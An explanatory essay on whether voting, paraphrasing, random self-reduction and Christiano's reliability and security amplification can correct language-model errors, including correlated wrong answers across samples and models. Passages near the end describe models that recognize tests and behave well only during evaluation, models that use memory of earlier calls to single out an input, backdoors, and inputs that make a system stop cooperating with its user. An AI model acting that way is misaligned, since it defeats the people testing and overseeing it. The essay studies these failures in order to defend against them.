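In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated models that drew samples independently but whose most likely wrong answer varied by question. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among samples when the vote was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Most of the agreement can therefore arise without any link between the samples beyond the shared question, and drawing more samples doesn't remove that link.

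In the extreme case, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and tests for it with 15 random samples. Most of a model's errors on a task can be of this kind. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so for the groups it represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one.

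### Asking several models

A user could ask different models instead, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

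The pattern isn't specific to law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. According to Zhang, Tang and colleagues, the paper found that when two models are both wrong, they agree 60% of the time overall. If a question had three equally likely wrong options, two models making independent mistakes would agree a third of the time.

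Different language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves how much shared causes of error limit the accuracy of a vote among models. Suppose something the models have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right on 10% of questions, and each is more likely to be right on the rest. As the number of models grows, the vote's error rate approaches 10% instead of zero, even if the models are otherwise independent.

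### Rewording the question

Rewording a question changes the input, so it looks more like a random self-reduction. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases checked for equal meaning, and took a majority vote over all the versions of each question. The vote was less accurate than the answer to the original wording in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4.1, voting changed accuracy from 38.3% to 38.4% on the factual set SimpleQA and lowered it from 94.4% to 90.9% on MATH-500.

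Wording still mattered for individual questions, and models often answered at least one version correctly after failing on others. Faghih and colleagues found that models recovered some of these correct answers by paraphrasing the question themselves. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to answers that stay the same under larger changes of wording, and reports that it beat ordinary majority voting by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points in five comparisons.

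Paraphrasing a question can correct mistakes caused by an unusual phrase, but every paraphrase has the same meaning, so a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will probably give that date however the user asks. Renaming the variables in a logical formula has the same limit, because an attacker can make a program give the wrong answer on every renamed copy.

### Long multiplication with a language model

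A user could correct a language model's errors in modular multiplication by querying it on random inputs. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on this, so the calculation below assumes an error rate.

Suppose a user wants a language model to compute xy mod R, where R has 20 digits, and starts a new conversation for each call. The model gives a wrong product for 5% of random pairs of numbers, averaged over its samples. For the user's pair, it gives the right product in 40% of samples and the same wrong product in the other 60%. Asking about this pair more times makes the wrong product more likely to win a majority vote.

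The multiplication corrector instead calls the model on four uniformly random pairs in each round, so the chance that any of the four products is wrong is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. At least 80% of rounds therefore give the right sum on average, and the user takes the most common sum:

| Method | Calls | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 40% |
| Ask 101 times and vote | 101 | 2% |
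| Random splits, 15 rounds | 60 | More than 99.5% |
| Random splits, 51 rounds | 204 | More than 99.9999% |

The model's outputs can vary from call to call, provided the calls are independent. The 5% includes errors caused by this variation, so the user doesn't need to hold the model's random choices constant.

However, the model has to be accurate on random 20-digit numbers, which are harder to multiply than most numbers people ask about. Suppose a model is always right about products like 12 × 15 but wrong on 30% of random 20-digit pairs. Splitting would replace one easy multiplication with four hard ones. If the errors were independent, only 24% of rounds would give the right sum.

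When the error rate is that high, the result also depends on what the wrong answers look like. If they are scattered over many values, the right sum will probably still be the most common. But if every wrong product is 1 too high, the most common sum will also be 1 too high, because a round is more likely to have exactly one wrong product (41% of rounds) than none.

Any computer can multiply 20-digit numbers, so this has little practical value. But it shows that a language model's unpredictability doesn't prevent self-correction when the task has a suitable identity. There is no known way to split a question about a contract as x is split into x1 + x2.

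### Models that remember earlier calls

The multiplication corrector fails if the user puts all four pairs in one conversation, because the model could then work out x and y and make every round give the same wrong sum.

Some of the methods described earlier still work in this situation. What matters is whether their proofs allow a single opponent that remembers everything it has received:

| Method | Does the guarantee survive memory? | Reason |
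|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check and certificates | Yes | The user makes no further calls |
| Graph isomorphism checker | Yes | Memory doesn't help predict the next coin flip |
| Checkers for #P-complete and PSPACE-complete functions | Yes | They use interactive proofs with a single prover |
| Discrete logarithm corrector | A wrong answer never passes | The user tests the answer by exponentiation |
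| Self-testers | No | The program can behave well only during the test |
| Multiplication and polynomial correctors | No | Several calls together can reveal x |
| Checkers for EXP-complete functions | No | They need provers that can't communicate |

The discrete logarithm corrector is unusual because its calls, even taken together, don't reveal x. Each call uses a fresh random r, so the numbers the program receives are independent and uniformly random. A program with memory could stop answering, but it couldn't single out x.

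*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes a similar property for some yes-or-no problems. If a user can turn any input into a random input with the same answer, the user can get help from a single machine while revealing at most the input's length and the answer. For example, when the question is whether a number is a square, the user can multiply it by a random square.

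Methods that fail when the model remembers earlier calls need each call to start without that memory. A user who runs an open-weight model can reset it after every call, but a user of a commercial chatbot has less control because the service may keep notes between conversations or link calls from the same account. Sending the calls to different providers would help only if the providers didn't share what they received.

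### Models that recognize a test

A model doesn't need memory to behave differently in a test. If test questions look different from users' requests, a single prompt may be enough for the model to distinguish them. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an AI system may behave as intended during training and evaluation, then cause harm under particular conditions in real use.

For multiplication, the self-tester and the self-corrector together prevent this. Both call the model only on uniformly random pairs, so if the user words all the prompts in the same way, nothing in a single call indicates whether it belongs to a test. A model without memory therefore can't be accurate in testing and inaccurate afterwards.

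This protection depends on never sending the user's own input to the model. On open-ended tasks, the model has to read the actual contract or email, so a model that behaves badly only on certain documents can recognize them. Consistency checks on forecasts or legal decisions have the same weakness.

### Reliability and security amplification

Alignment researchers have looked for similar guarantees for systems that give advice or make decisions. In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which uses a system that usually behaves well to build one that fails less often. In his version, three copies of the system discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, at least two of the three fail about 0.03% of the time. Two well-behaved copies can outvote a bad one if they recognize each other's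 good proposals.

This works only if the failures are independent. If an input makes the system fail 90% of the time, at least two of the three copies will fail on it 97% of the time. Christiano therefore treated bad inputs separately, under security amplification, which aims to make such inputs much harder to find.

His main idea was to divide a task among many copies so that none sees the whole input. In *Universality and security amplification*, an attack is a series of messages that makes the system stop cooperating with its user. Suppose the copies can keep dividing any question into simpler ones until they reach questions that can't be divided further. If all of those are too simple to contain an attack, no copy will receive one.

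A system might fail whenever it reads a certain sentence. If several copies of the system each read only one word and answer questions about it, together they may be able to work out the sentence's meaning without any copy seeing all of it. The copies could also choose their messages to each other partly at random, which would make it harder for an attacker to force a harmful sentence to appear.

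This resembles self-correction, because it aims to avoid bad inputs without first finding them. But dividing up a question doesn't make each call's distribution independent of x, as a random self-reduction does. If the question is about a contract, the copies still read text from it, so whoever wrote the contract has some control over what each copy reads. Christiano still found the general approach plausible, but later wrote that his original procedure for dividing tasks can't work on its own.

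### The UK AI Security Institute's agenda

In its agenda, the Institute asks for theorems that would put such proposals on a firmer basis. One starting point is prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each one is to be true. Existing theorems show that the first system's claims are correct most of the time if both systems follow their best strategies, but these theorems apply only when there are several independent pieces of evidence.

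The agenda asks whether researchers could prove something like a threshold theorem for arguments in ordinary language. In computing, a threshold theorem shows that if each component fails rarely enough, adding redundant components can make the whole calculation as reliable as the user wants. A language version would need a definition of a faulty step in an argument and a reason to expect that faults don't all have the same cause.

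The agenda treats the independence of evidence as a separate open problem. An AI system could supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source, which would make people overconfident. Using human judges doesn't solve this, because they share biases too. Another question in the agenda is how to get a model's honest best guess when no perfect answer exists, since current theorems about debate give no guarantees in that case.

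On backdoors, it refers to work by Goldwasser, Christiano and their colleagues and asks for a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million in its first round to more than 60 projects on all aspects of alignment, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

### Can dividing up the task help?

The hopeful argument is that an open-ended task may contain many small steps that a user can check exactly. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of research notes, cites MAKER, a system that completed a million steps without an error by voting on independent samples. It argues that an imperfect check is useful if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and that enough such checks can make the result reliable if their errors are sufficiently independent.

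If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, it has practically no chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 samples is wrong less than once in two billion steps, which puts the chance of any mistake in a million steps below 0.05%. But one step on which the model is usually wrong would be enough to spoil the result, and extra votes on that step would make failure more likely. MAKER's steps also had exact checks, which most open-ended tasks lack.

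Steps with algebraic structure can be checked or corrected even if the model's mistakes aren't independent, and each new identity that a tool like Bitween finds could make another kind of step correctable. For example, if a model has to multiply large matrices while designing a bridge, the user can check every product. But ordinary software already does many of these steps reliably, and the model's harder decisions, such as what loads the bridge must withstand, satisfy no known identity.

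Bay and Yearick are more sceptical about sampling. They argue that the bottleneck is recognizing a right answer rather than generating one, and that most tasks have no reliable way to recognize one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that consensus among models doesn't make answers more reliable, so improvements have to come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in sources.

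Dividing a task also creates a new place for mistakes. A user could verify every total and growth calculation in a business plan, but if the model assumed that customers would pay twice what they are willing to, the plan would pass all of those checks and still fail.
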